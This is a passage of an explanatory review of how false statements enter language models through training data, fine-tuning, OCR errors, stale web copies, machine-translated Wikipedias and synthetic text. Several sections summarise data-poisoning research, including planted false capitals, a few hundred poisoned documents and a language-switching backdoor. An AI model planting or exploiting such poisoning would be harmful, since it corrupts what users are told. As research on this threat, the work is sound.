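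False statements affect a model even before it reaches the tipping point. At 500 statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a test that records only the preferred answer would have marked those 15 correct. But in those cases, the true name was about 100 million times as likely as the false one per token before the false training, and 1.2 times as likely afterwards.

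Tian and Rizoiu then played a guessing game with the models to check whether they would use the false capitals. The game has a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one, but the model never sees it. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed program chooses the city that best fits the answers. The questions are arranged so that one wrong answer can't change the choice. The program normally chooses the false capital only if the model favours it on at least three of the four questions that list just one of the two capitals.

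The results for four of the eight models are below. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and the arrows run from the copy trained on true statements to the copy trained on false ones.

| Model | Prefers the false capital in direct tests | False capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
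| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

False training made the eight models choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often in the game. The game's error correction explains only part of the gap between these results and the direct test. The smallest model had favoured the false capital every time in the direct test, but on a single question that separated the two cities, it favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

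Quadrupling the statements per country from 1,000 to 4,000 strengthened the effect less than fourfold. The increase in false choices went from 10.3 points to 17.2 for Gemma, and from 1.7 to 4.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Tian and Rizoiu wrote the statements from only five templates, so the models may have learned mostly shallow word associations, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals.

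In the game, the models' accuracy also fell by more than their choices of the false capital rose. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its false choices rose by 10.3. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the program can end up at a third city that appeared in neither set of statements. Someone looking only for "Berlin" in the model's mistakes would miss these errors.

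Broad tests did not detect the change here either. On MMLU, a collection of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, one model scored 4.39 points lower after training on false statements. But the copy trained on true statements lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance.

The false statements made up about 21% of the training tokens with 500 statements per country and 35% with 1,000. The share Alber and colleagues used was less than a ten-thousandth of that. The two studies' shares aren't really comparable, since most of the remaining text in both was about something else.

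### Wrong examples in a fine-tuning set

A fine-tuning set is small and usually covers one kind of task, so the share of wrong examples in the whole set is nearly the same as the share among examples on a given point. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law. They varied the proportion of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. Another language model graded the fine-tuned model's answers to about 100 new questions in each field.

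Ouyang and colleagues claim in their abstract that performance degrades "dramatically" even when only 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect, but in their results section they describe the effects of the same amounts as insignificant. Their figures support the results section. The table shows how many answers the grader marked as poor or dangerous after training with obviously wrong examples.

| Wrong examples in training | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
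|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave 4 poor or dangerous answers in coding, one more than the version trained on 10% wrong examples. The serious damage came when the share of wrong examples rose from half to three-quarters.

Some evidence supports the more alarming reading. The untuned model gave 89 "excellent" answers in finance, and the version trained on data with 10% obviously wrong examples gave only 16. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct examples, so they can't tell whether the drop came from the wrong examples or from the style of the training answers, which could have been shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own.

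They also tested subtly wrong examples, which appeared to do less harm. With 75% wrong examples in law, for example, 10 answers were poor or dangerous instead of 41. But a language model grader may miss subtle mistakes, so the real difference could be smaller.

The 600 wrong examples, a tenth of this training set, did little visible harm. They had to compete with 5,400 correct answers to the same kind of question. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents in far larger training sets, but those sets contained almost nothing that competed with the documents.

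### Repeating a claim

Five hundred copies of a false page may affect a model differently from five hundred pages that make the same claim in different words. Once a model has learned a string, further identical copies barely change the model, and developers find exact copies more easily than paraphrases.

Sun, Miller and colleagues studied paraphrases in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). They wrote five absurd two-sentence claims, such as that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. They then generated 200 paraphrases of each claim and added them to the fine-tuning data of PaLM-8B, a Google model. They tested the model's memory by checking whether it predicted the odd words, such as "Uranus" and "toilet", in the right places.

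The model still learned to predict all the odd words when it trained on one of the versions only once every 1,200 steps. Its predictions improved in a jump each time, and most of each gain lasted until the next version appeared. But each step used only two examples, so a single false paragraph made up half of the text in that step. Pretraining batches are far larger, though Sun and colleagues did try batches of up to 32 with a smaller model.

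Bad examples may even have more effect when they are spread across batches. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more bad examples when these were packed densely into the same batches, though in their experiments this only mattered at densities that are unlikely in ordinary data. They suggest, without having tested it, that this happens because training adjusts the weights once per batch. Ten bad documents in one batch produce one adjustment, but spread across ten batches they produce ten.

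### How long the false fact stays

Sun and colleagues also found that once the false paragraphs stopped, the model forgot quickly at first, and then the forgetting levelled off. Even when it had been trained on a claim only 10 times, it still predicted some of the odd words 10,000 steps later. The results were similar for models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters.

Sun and colleagues compared each absurd claim with two other paragraphs that used the same odd words, one that made ordinary sense and one that scrambled the words of the claim. The model forgot both much sooner. Surprise alone can't explain why the absurd claims lasted longer, since scrambled text is at least as hard to predict. They compare the pattern to human memory, in which people tend to remember what is new but still understandable, though the comparison doesn't explain how this happens in a network.

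The absurd claims also affected the model's answers to unrelated questions. After learning that mammals had arrived 79 million years ago, the model used 79 for their running speed and for the distance they travelled. The sensible and scrambled versions caused much less of this.

The false claims probably lasted so long because later training on the main task moved the model's weights in an almost unrelated direction, so it did little to undo them. Sun and colleagues compared the direction in which each kind of text moved the weights, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two blocks of false paragraphs scored 0.88 with each other, while the false paragraphs and the main task scored 0.003.

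The researchers used the same separation to erase the claims. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the accumulated changes to the weights and cancelled the rest. The model's ability to predict the odd words dropped almost to zero, while its performance on the main task hardly suffered. The method worked whether the false paragraph appeared once in 800 steps or more than 20 times as often. But it discards small changes whether the facts behind them are true or false, so it might also erase rare true facts. The evidence is also limited to five bizarre claims on an older model, and the ability to predict "toilet" falls far short of showing that the model believes the story.

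Tian and Rizoiu found that more ordinary falsehoods also persisted. After teaching models the false capitals, they continued training on geography text that left out the affected countries. False answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts.

Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor weaken slowly during further training on clean data, at speeds that varied with how they had introduced it. Chang and colleagues (2024), whom Tian and Rizoiu cite, also found that facts faded as pretraining continued. The studies differ too much in models and methods to give a general forgetting rate.

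Part of a false account can also fade while the rest stays. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. The police said they had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The posts supplied 100 passages, or 1.76% of the training tokens.

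The false claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 of the trained models' 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of those 15 answers included the original figure, 183. Others had 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

When the researchers asked directly how many people had been charged, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48 as training went on. Most of those 183s became 133. In a simple test of whether the count was above 50 or 100, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Wrong results also rose in models with neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the posts account for only part of the rise.

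### When the truth comes later

Ordinary pretraining usually continues to include correct text on a subject. Tian and Rizoiu imitated this by taking models that had learned false capitals and training them on the true ones. In one version of the experiment, false statements had completely replaced the true ones in the earlier training. After 2,048 updates on true statements, these models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests but chose the right city in only 10.8% of games, where random guessing would score 12.5%. Models that had the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals chose correctly in 88.4% of games.

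The models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they hadn't gone back to the false facts. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost random. In a milder version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would in most real corpora. The models in that version still chose correctly in 82.7% of games after correction, so the collapse may be specific to the harsher version.

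The result also comes from only one small model. Other models in the study lost the ability to play the game after the extra training even if they had never learned anything false, so their failures can't be attributed to the falsehoods. The experiment is a reason to test more than the direct answer after a correction, but it gives little basis for predicting how often correction fails.

### From planted errors to accidental ones

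An attacker can choose one subject, make every document agree and state the claim at length, whereas accidental errors are usually scattered. If 0.001% of the tokens in a trillion-token corpus are wrong by accident, that is 10 million wrong tokens, ten times as many as in Alber and colleagues' vaccine experiment at the same percentage. Spread over 100 million facts, they amount to one error for every ten facts. For most of those facts, many correct statements would outweigh a single error. The 0.001% figure from the vaccine experiment is therefore not a general limit on how much error a corpus can contain.

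Accidental errors are more dangerous when few documents cover a fact. In The Pile, Alber and colleagues found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common medical concepts, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. The same 50 wrong pages would be a tiny share of the pages on blood pressure but could be the majority for a little-used drug. If only two documents state a fact, a misprint in one of them makes half of the evidence wrong.

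They are also more dangerous when people copy them. Suppose a reference site prints the wrong dose for that drug and 300 other sites copy the entry, while 40 pages have the right dose. The false pages make up 88% of those giving a dose, and they are as coherent as anything an attacker would write, though no one intended the error. The bushfire posts are closer to the worst kind of accident, because people worked the claim into a story about who was to blame instead of copying a bare entry.

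## How do collecting and cleaning data put false statements into a training corpus?

Developers take much of a typical corpus from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. False statements can enter at any step of collecting and cleaning a corpus, but it is usually easier to show that an error is in the corpus than that a model learned it.

### Words joined across two columns

Software that converts a scanned page to text has to recognize the letters and work out the order of the words. If it reads straight across a two-column page instead of finishing the left column first, it joins lines in the left column to unrelated lines in the right.

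The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably arose when a digitised page was read straight across its two columns. Electron microscopy is a way of making images of very small things, and a vegetative cell is a bacterium that is growing rather than dormant. In a 1959 article on bacteria, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to the digitisation of two papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

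The phrase seems to have arisen independently a second time. Two Iranian papers used it in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a small translation error would produce it. Both papers appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so no modern chatbot can have been responsible for them.

A Russian chemist who looks for fraud in research noticed the phrase in a paper on waste water and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published work. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also looks for research fraud, searched for other examples and suggested the 1959 article as the source. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that he thought an AI model might have picked up the phrase and repeated it in text that a network of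 fraudsters then plagiarised.

By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers on Google Scholar. Springer Nature retracted the waste-water paper in 2024 for reasons including suspect peer review and odd wording. MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another paper. Elsevier at first defended the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. It later issued a correction.

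Snoswell and colleagues, at the Queensland University of Technology, then tested whether language models would produce the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". They gave each model part of the text of the 1950s papers and checked how it continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely completions from a later version, GPT-3.5, all contained it. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

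These tests show that several models had learned to complete this text with the nonsense phrase. The researchers inferred that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl by comparing what companies had published about their training data. They did not find the misread page in the archive, which runs to millions of gigabytes. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, they could make this inference only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

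The comparison with older models doesn't establish the date either. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 might have failed to learn the phrase even if its corpus contained it. GPT-3 could also have learned the phrase from the Iranian papers.

A model can complete a passage from the misread article without believing that the technique exists. The published tests don't show whether a model would recommend it to a student who asked how to photograph a cell wall. No one has shown that the phrase in the later papers came from a chatbot, though that is a reasonable guess for some of them.

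### Scanners that guess

Older scanning software tends to leave visible errors, such as "rn" in place of "m". Many newer systems are vision-language models, which generate text from the image much as a chatbot generates a reply. They fill in unclear parts of the image based on patterns in language, so their mistakes can be good English.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested this by altering about 5% of the characters in a text and checking how well different systems transcribed the unaltered words. Two traditional programs, Tesseract and docTR, made 1.2 to 2.7 times as many errors on these words as on clean text. One general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-4B, made up to 7.3 times as many.

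Accuracy on clean text did not predict how often a model would get intact words wrong when nearby words were scrambled. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean text. With scrambled words nearby, Gemini's error rate on intact words rose 1.2-fold, while Qwen's rose 6.3-fold, to about one word in 45.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, describes the same weakness on badly degraded pages, where relying on likely wording becomes a liability. The character error rate (CER), the usual measure of transcription quality, gives every character the same weight. If a system turns 1931 into 1913 on a page of 2,000 characters, it gets only two characters wrong, so the page has an excellent error rate of 0.1% despite the wrong date.

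Some corpus builders use another model to check for scanning errors. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes one called OCRerrcr, trained on about 1,000 documents with errors marked by hand. It labels individual tokens that look wrong, which makes it more precise than a companion tool that scores whole documents, but too slow to run easily on a very large corpus. Such a tool is probably better at catching a misreading like "rnicroscopy" than a wrong but plausible year, since nothing in the text shows that the year is wrong.

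### Old copies of pages

Software can also put a false statement into the corpus by accurately copying a page that is out of date. If a 2019 article names a town's mayor and the town elects a new one in 2022, a model trained in 2023 may learn the wrong name from a sentence that was true when someone wrote it.

Companies usually publish a cutoff date for a model, and users tend to assume its knowledge is current up to that date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested this assumption by collecting about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version and called the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

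Three models trained on The Pile best fitted the versions of Wikipedia articles from March 2020, when the makers of The Pile had copied Wikipedia. The RedPajama model best fitted versions from mid-2019, even though its corpus included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data from several models for copies of the articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama's corpus, more than 80% of the copies dated from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, whose 2023 releases contain versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, so adding a new release also adds a lot of old text.

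Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, should have removed many of these copies, but it missed those with trivial differences such as extra spaces or changed citation numbers. The makers of C4, a cleaned version of one Common Crawl release, kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, yet Cheng and colleagues found two C4 documents with the same passage. The makers of the RefinedWeb corpus excluded wikipedia.org, but other websites had copied its articles, so a model trained on RefinedWeb still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020.

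Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile includes three copies of a 2020 version of Wikipedia by design. When outside researchers deduplicated The Pile and trained the same model on it, the model's effective cutoff moved earlier, because deduplication had removed the extra copies of the newest version but left older versions from Common Crawl.

An old article and its update may be identical except for one important sentence. A program that removes only exact duplicates keeps both, while one that also removes near-duplicates keeps a single copy, which may be the outdated one unless the program is set to prefer the newer. *RedPajama* (2024) describes processing a later version of its corpus from the newest crawl to the oldest, an order that should favour recent copies.

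An effective cutoff is indirect evidence that a model has learned something false. It is based on a comparison of wording, and most of what Wikipedia said in 2019 was still true in 2023. A model can match the 2019 text overall and still correctly answer who became mayor in 2022.

### Asking models about dated events

Newer studies test models with questions instead. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions, such as when an actor died, about unpredictable events reported in the news between 2021 and 2025. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score dropped suddenly. The table compares those dates with the cutoff the company published and the one the model gave when asked.

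| Model | Company's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |

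Asking a model for its training cutoff is evidently a poor way to learn it. The date the company gives is better but may apply only to the most recent training data. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the lower score for the middle period reflects a later stage of training on less text.

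That may be right, but more than a dozen models in the study, from nine companies, show a drop in February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies changed their training data in the same month. The questions may have become harder then, or the web may have changed. Refusals also lower the scores. Claude declined 46.8% of the questions from the middle period, and a model trained to be cautious may decline a question it could have answered.

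GPT-OSS-120B has the more worrying pattern, because a model that knows little about recent events does less harm if it declines to answer. After GPT-OSS-120B's drop in September 2023, it still tried to answer about two-thirds of the questions, and its average score was only 0.19.

A decline in knowledge can also take months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026 about financial facts that had just become public, such as an interest-rate decision. The paper fits a curve that stays high, falls, then stays low to each model's monthly scores to date the start and end of the decline. The end dates and the precision of their estimates varied from model to model. Users can tell very little from a single published cutoff about how well a model knows facts that became public between the start and end dates.

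Other results suggest that outdated text doesn't usually override newer text. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined 2.7 million facts with dates, extracted from GPT-4.1. As expected, the number of facts fell steeply for dates around OpenAI's stated cutoff of 1 June 2024. This drop shows when the model's knowledge ends, but not whether the model has replaced older facts with newer ones.

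*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. Models answered questions about current medical guidelines and about earlier versions of the same guidelines, with the year named. Their accuracy on the old versions was only about 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. If models had learned medicine mostly from outdated pages, they would probably have done better on the old versions. But recalling what a guideline said in a particular year is also a harder task, which may explain part of the gap.

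An outdated answer can have two causes. If a mayor left office after the model's training ended, cleaning the corpus could not have prevented the error. If she left two years before training ended, the corpus probably contained the newer name, but the model still gave the old one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates such cases by comparing each answer with the model's cutoff and a dated list of everyone who has held the post. Pęzik and colleagues describe a case that seems to be of the first type. Llama 3.1 70B gave advice on lead in factory workers' blood based on older American standards and didn't mention a stricter European limit of February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

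### Wikipedias that few people can check

Some sources contain false statements before anyone collects them, and the smaller editions of Wikipedia are a well-documented example. Wikipedia exists in more than 340 languages, and for many of the smaller ones it is among the largest collections of text online. Developers who want a model to handle such a language therefore have little else to train it on.

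*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Jacob Judah, MIT Technology Review, September 2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia and found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of it, many of them by pasting in machine translations. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Wehr eventually asked Wikipedia to close the Greenlandic edition, and it agreed.

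Bad machine translations can become training data for later translation programs, which then repeat the errors. A program with little Greenlandic to learn from produces poor Greenlandic, someone pastes it into Wikipedia, and the developers of the next program collect it as an example of the language. Because the errors come from a few programs, they are likely to repeat the same wrong word in the same places, which makes them coherent errors. A small language also has few correct pages to outweigh them.

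Judah gives examples of models making such errors. For the Fulfulde word for January, Google Translate gave June, and ChatGPT gave August or September. But nobody has traced these answers to particular Wikipedia articles, and a model that had seen hardly any Fulfulde would also guess badly. Judah presents strong evidence about the state of the corpus but only weak evidence about what the models learned from it. A controlled test would train one model with the translated articles and another without them.

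Like Wikipedia, other web text can be a weak source for small languages. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had speakers check samples from 205 collections of web text, each supposedly in a single language. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text. The problem usually began when a program misidentified the language of a page.

### Why a model names the wrong developer

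Chatbots now write a lot of the text on the web, and some of it is about the chatbots themselves. For example, ChatGPT correctly tells a user that OpenAI made it. If the user posts the conversation online and another company collects the page, it becomes a training example of how an AI assistant answers a question about its maker. A model trained on enough of these examples will predict "OpenAI" after "I was made by", even if another company trained it.

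This happened to xAI's chatbot Grok in December 2023, when it refused a request, saying it violated OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that the company had accidentally picked some of it up. Outsiders rarely get such direct confirmation of an error's source. Companies can prevent the problem fairly easily by including the right name in post-training examples or in the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. It therefore tends to appear when they forget to do this or when an unusual prompt gets around it.

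*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, a 2024 study, tested 27 models and found that about 26% of them misidentified themselves. It compared the models' outputs more widely and concluded that hallucination was a better explanation than copying, although people often take a wrong name as proof that one company has copied another's model. A January 2026 paper counted 11 cases of misidentification among 41 models in an appendix, but it used unusual prompts, so its figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will see a wrong name.

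The wrong name is easy to notice because everyone knows the right one, but other false statements in model-written text are harder to spot. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) checked 40 training answers written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. Eleven contained at least one clearly false claim, typically an invented but precise detail such as a minimum score or a statistic credited to a real organisation. A single AI judge did the checking, and with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 43%.

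### Model collapse

A more general worry is training models on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. In 2024 Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues publicised this problem widely with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours in response to a prompt about medieval architecture.

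Rare information goes first, for a simple statistical reason. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain bridge, and that a model reproduces this proportion exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents for its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the bridge is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If that happens, a successor trained only on those documents can't learn that the bridge exists, and neither can any later model in the chain. These models are missing a fact rather than learning a false one.

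The experiment replaced the training data completely in each generation, and critics pointed out that nobody does this. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding the new data to it. They proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If E is the error of the first model, then

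error after n generations, replacing = n × E

error after n generations, accumulating ≤ (π² / 6) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

When new model-generated data replaces old data, each generation of models adds its own sampling error to the errors it inherited, so the total error grows without limit. When data accumulates instead, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, so it shifts the result by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total squared error stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. In experiments with small language models, loss likewise rose when data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

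This answers the claim that collapse is inevitable, but a bounded error can still be larger than a developer would like. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed in a different mathematical setting that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can keep the error from falling below a certain level, so that collecting more of the same mixture stops helping. The two results are compatible because the first concerns whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while the second concerns how far more data can reduce them.

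In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued that researchers were using eight different definitions of "model collapse" and that the most alarming predictions depended on conditions unlike real practice. The same year, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reported mixed results from large training runs. Models trained on one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that model collapse theory predicts.

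A developer who keeps human-written text in the corpus therefore has little reason to expect the model's output to collapse into nonsense. But research on collapse mostly measures average loss, which can stay low even when the corpus contains many specific false claims. If a popular chatbot gives the same wrong date to thousands of people who then publish it, keeping the human-written text preserves the true date but doesn't stop the wrong one from outnumbering it.

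### What a quality filter measures

Developers routinely discard most of the web text they collect, but their filters don't necessarily remove false statements. The simplest filters apply fixed rules. The filters for C4, for instance, removed pages with obscene words, standard template text or computer code, without checking whether the pages were true.

Other filters learn from examples of good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a chosen collection of better text, including Wikipedia and books, from ordinary Common Crawl pages, then favoured pages that resembled the collection. For FineWeb-Edu in 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had a Llama model rate several hundred thousand pages for their educational value, then trained a small classifier on those ratings to rate the rest.

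Both methods score features that tend to accompany accuracy, such as careful grammar and an explanatory tone. A page that wrongly dates a bridge's opening to 1913 has these features as much as a page with the correct year, 1931. The filter would need to store the correct date to tell them apart, and a small classifier that has to process billions of pages doesn't store that kind of detail.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt a quality filter like GPT-3's and found that its scores did not correlate with the factual reliability of news sources. The filter favoured school newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban areas. A filter of this type can therefore discard a true but clumsy page from a local history society and keep a polished false one, raising the proportion of false text on that subject in the corpus.

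"Vegetative electron microscopy" would easily get through filtering, because most of the text around it is ordinary scientific prose. As Snoswell and colleagues point out, a developer could delete every document that contains the phrase, but this would also delete the articles that explain why it is nonsense. This method also works only for errors that someone has already found.

The problem is worse in languages with poor Wikipedias. CCNet, a widely used set of tools, ranks web pages by their perplexity under a small language model trained on the Wikipedia of the same language. This assumes that Wikipedia is well written. If most of a language's Wikipedia came from a translation program, CCNet would tend to give its best scores to more of that program's output and could reject pages written by people who speak the language.

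## How can fine-tuning and feedback teach a model false things?

A corpus may include a fact thousands of times, but a fine-tuning set often includes a question only once, with one answer that the model learns to imitate. Training on a wrong answer can teach the model something false, and sometimes training on a true answer can too. In reinforcement learning, the errors come from the person or system that scores the model's answers.

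### Wrong answers against existing knowledge

Suppose a pretrained model, asked for Australia's capital, gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 and Sydney 0.02. Fine-tuning uses the same gradient formula as pretraining, so an example with the right answer gives Canberra's score a push of only 0.05, while one with the wrong answer gives Sydney's a push of 0.98. The wrong example pushes about 20 times as hard because the model already assigned a high probability to the right answer.

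This advantage doesn't last. If the fine-tuning set repeats the question and one example in ten says Sydney, Canberra stays well ahead. But if the question appears only once, with the wrong answer, no other example corrects it directly, so the result depends on how firmly the model learned the right answer in pretraining and how long fine-tuning goes on.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three small or old models after fine-tuning them on datasets with deliberate errors. In one task, the models classified reviews as positive or negative. The researchers either reversed some of the labels or added typing errors to the reviews without changing the labels. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each model classified correctly after fine-tuning.

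| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean examples | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Qwen2's result is the clearest sign of wrong answers overriding something the model could already do. With 40% wrong labels, it did worse than before any fine-tuning. (The other two models scored near zero at first, probably because they didn't yet reply in the required form.)

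In a translation task, the researchers replaced 40% of the French translations with unrelated sentences. Llama-2's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. This is consistent with random errors, such as unrelated sentences, doing less harm than coherent ones, such as reversed labels.

However, the results are too uneven to be conclusive. On questions about a passage, Llama-2 scored 85.7 after clean training, 52.2 when 30% of the training answers were random, and 73.9 when 40% were. More errors are unlikely to do less harm, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

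The researchers also compared the internal activations of models trained on clean and wrong labels. The early layers stayed similar, and most of the difference was in later layers, which held more information about the task. But in all three tasks the prompt contained the review, passage or sentence that the model needed, so none tested the model's recall of stored facts, such as a country's capital. For questions that draw on a model's knowledge, Ouyang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o suggest that training does serious damage only when most of the answers are wrong.

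### True answers the model did not know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested an older suspicion that training a model to give answers it doesn't know also teaches it to make things up. The researchers took questions from a public database of facts and asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each one 170 times with varied prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

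The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size, each with a different share of facts the model didn't know. Every answer in these sets was correct. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly when training stopped at its best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the set, and after 50 passes.

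| Facts in the fine-tuning set | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model always knew them | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Model sometimes knew them | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Model never knew them | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through a set of true but unfamiliar facts, the model got wrong nearly half of the questions it had once answered reliably. The damage came late because the model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When it performed best, it had learned only a few of the unfamiliar facts.

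Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula described most of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is known facts and half is unknown, learning the unknown half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

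The errors also spread to other kinds of question, so training on unknown places could raise errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a habit of answering without relevant knowledge. When they replaced the unknown answers in the half-and-half set with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it. This supports their explanation, but the replacement also removed the new facts, so the result doesn't rule out that learning those facts had damaged the old ones. They also tested only one model.

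### Confidence about unknown people

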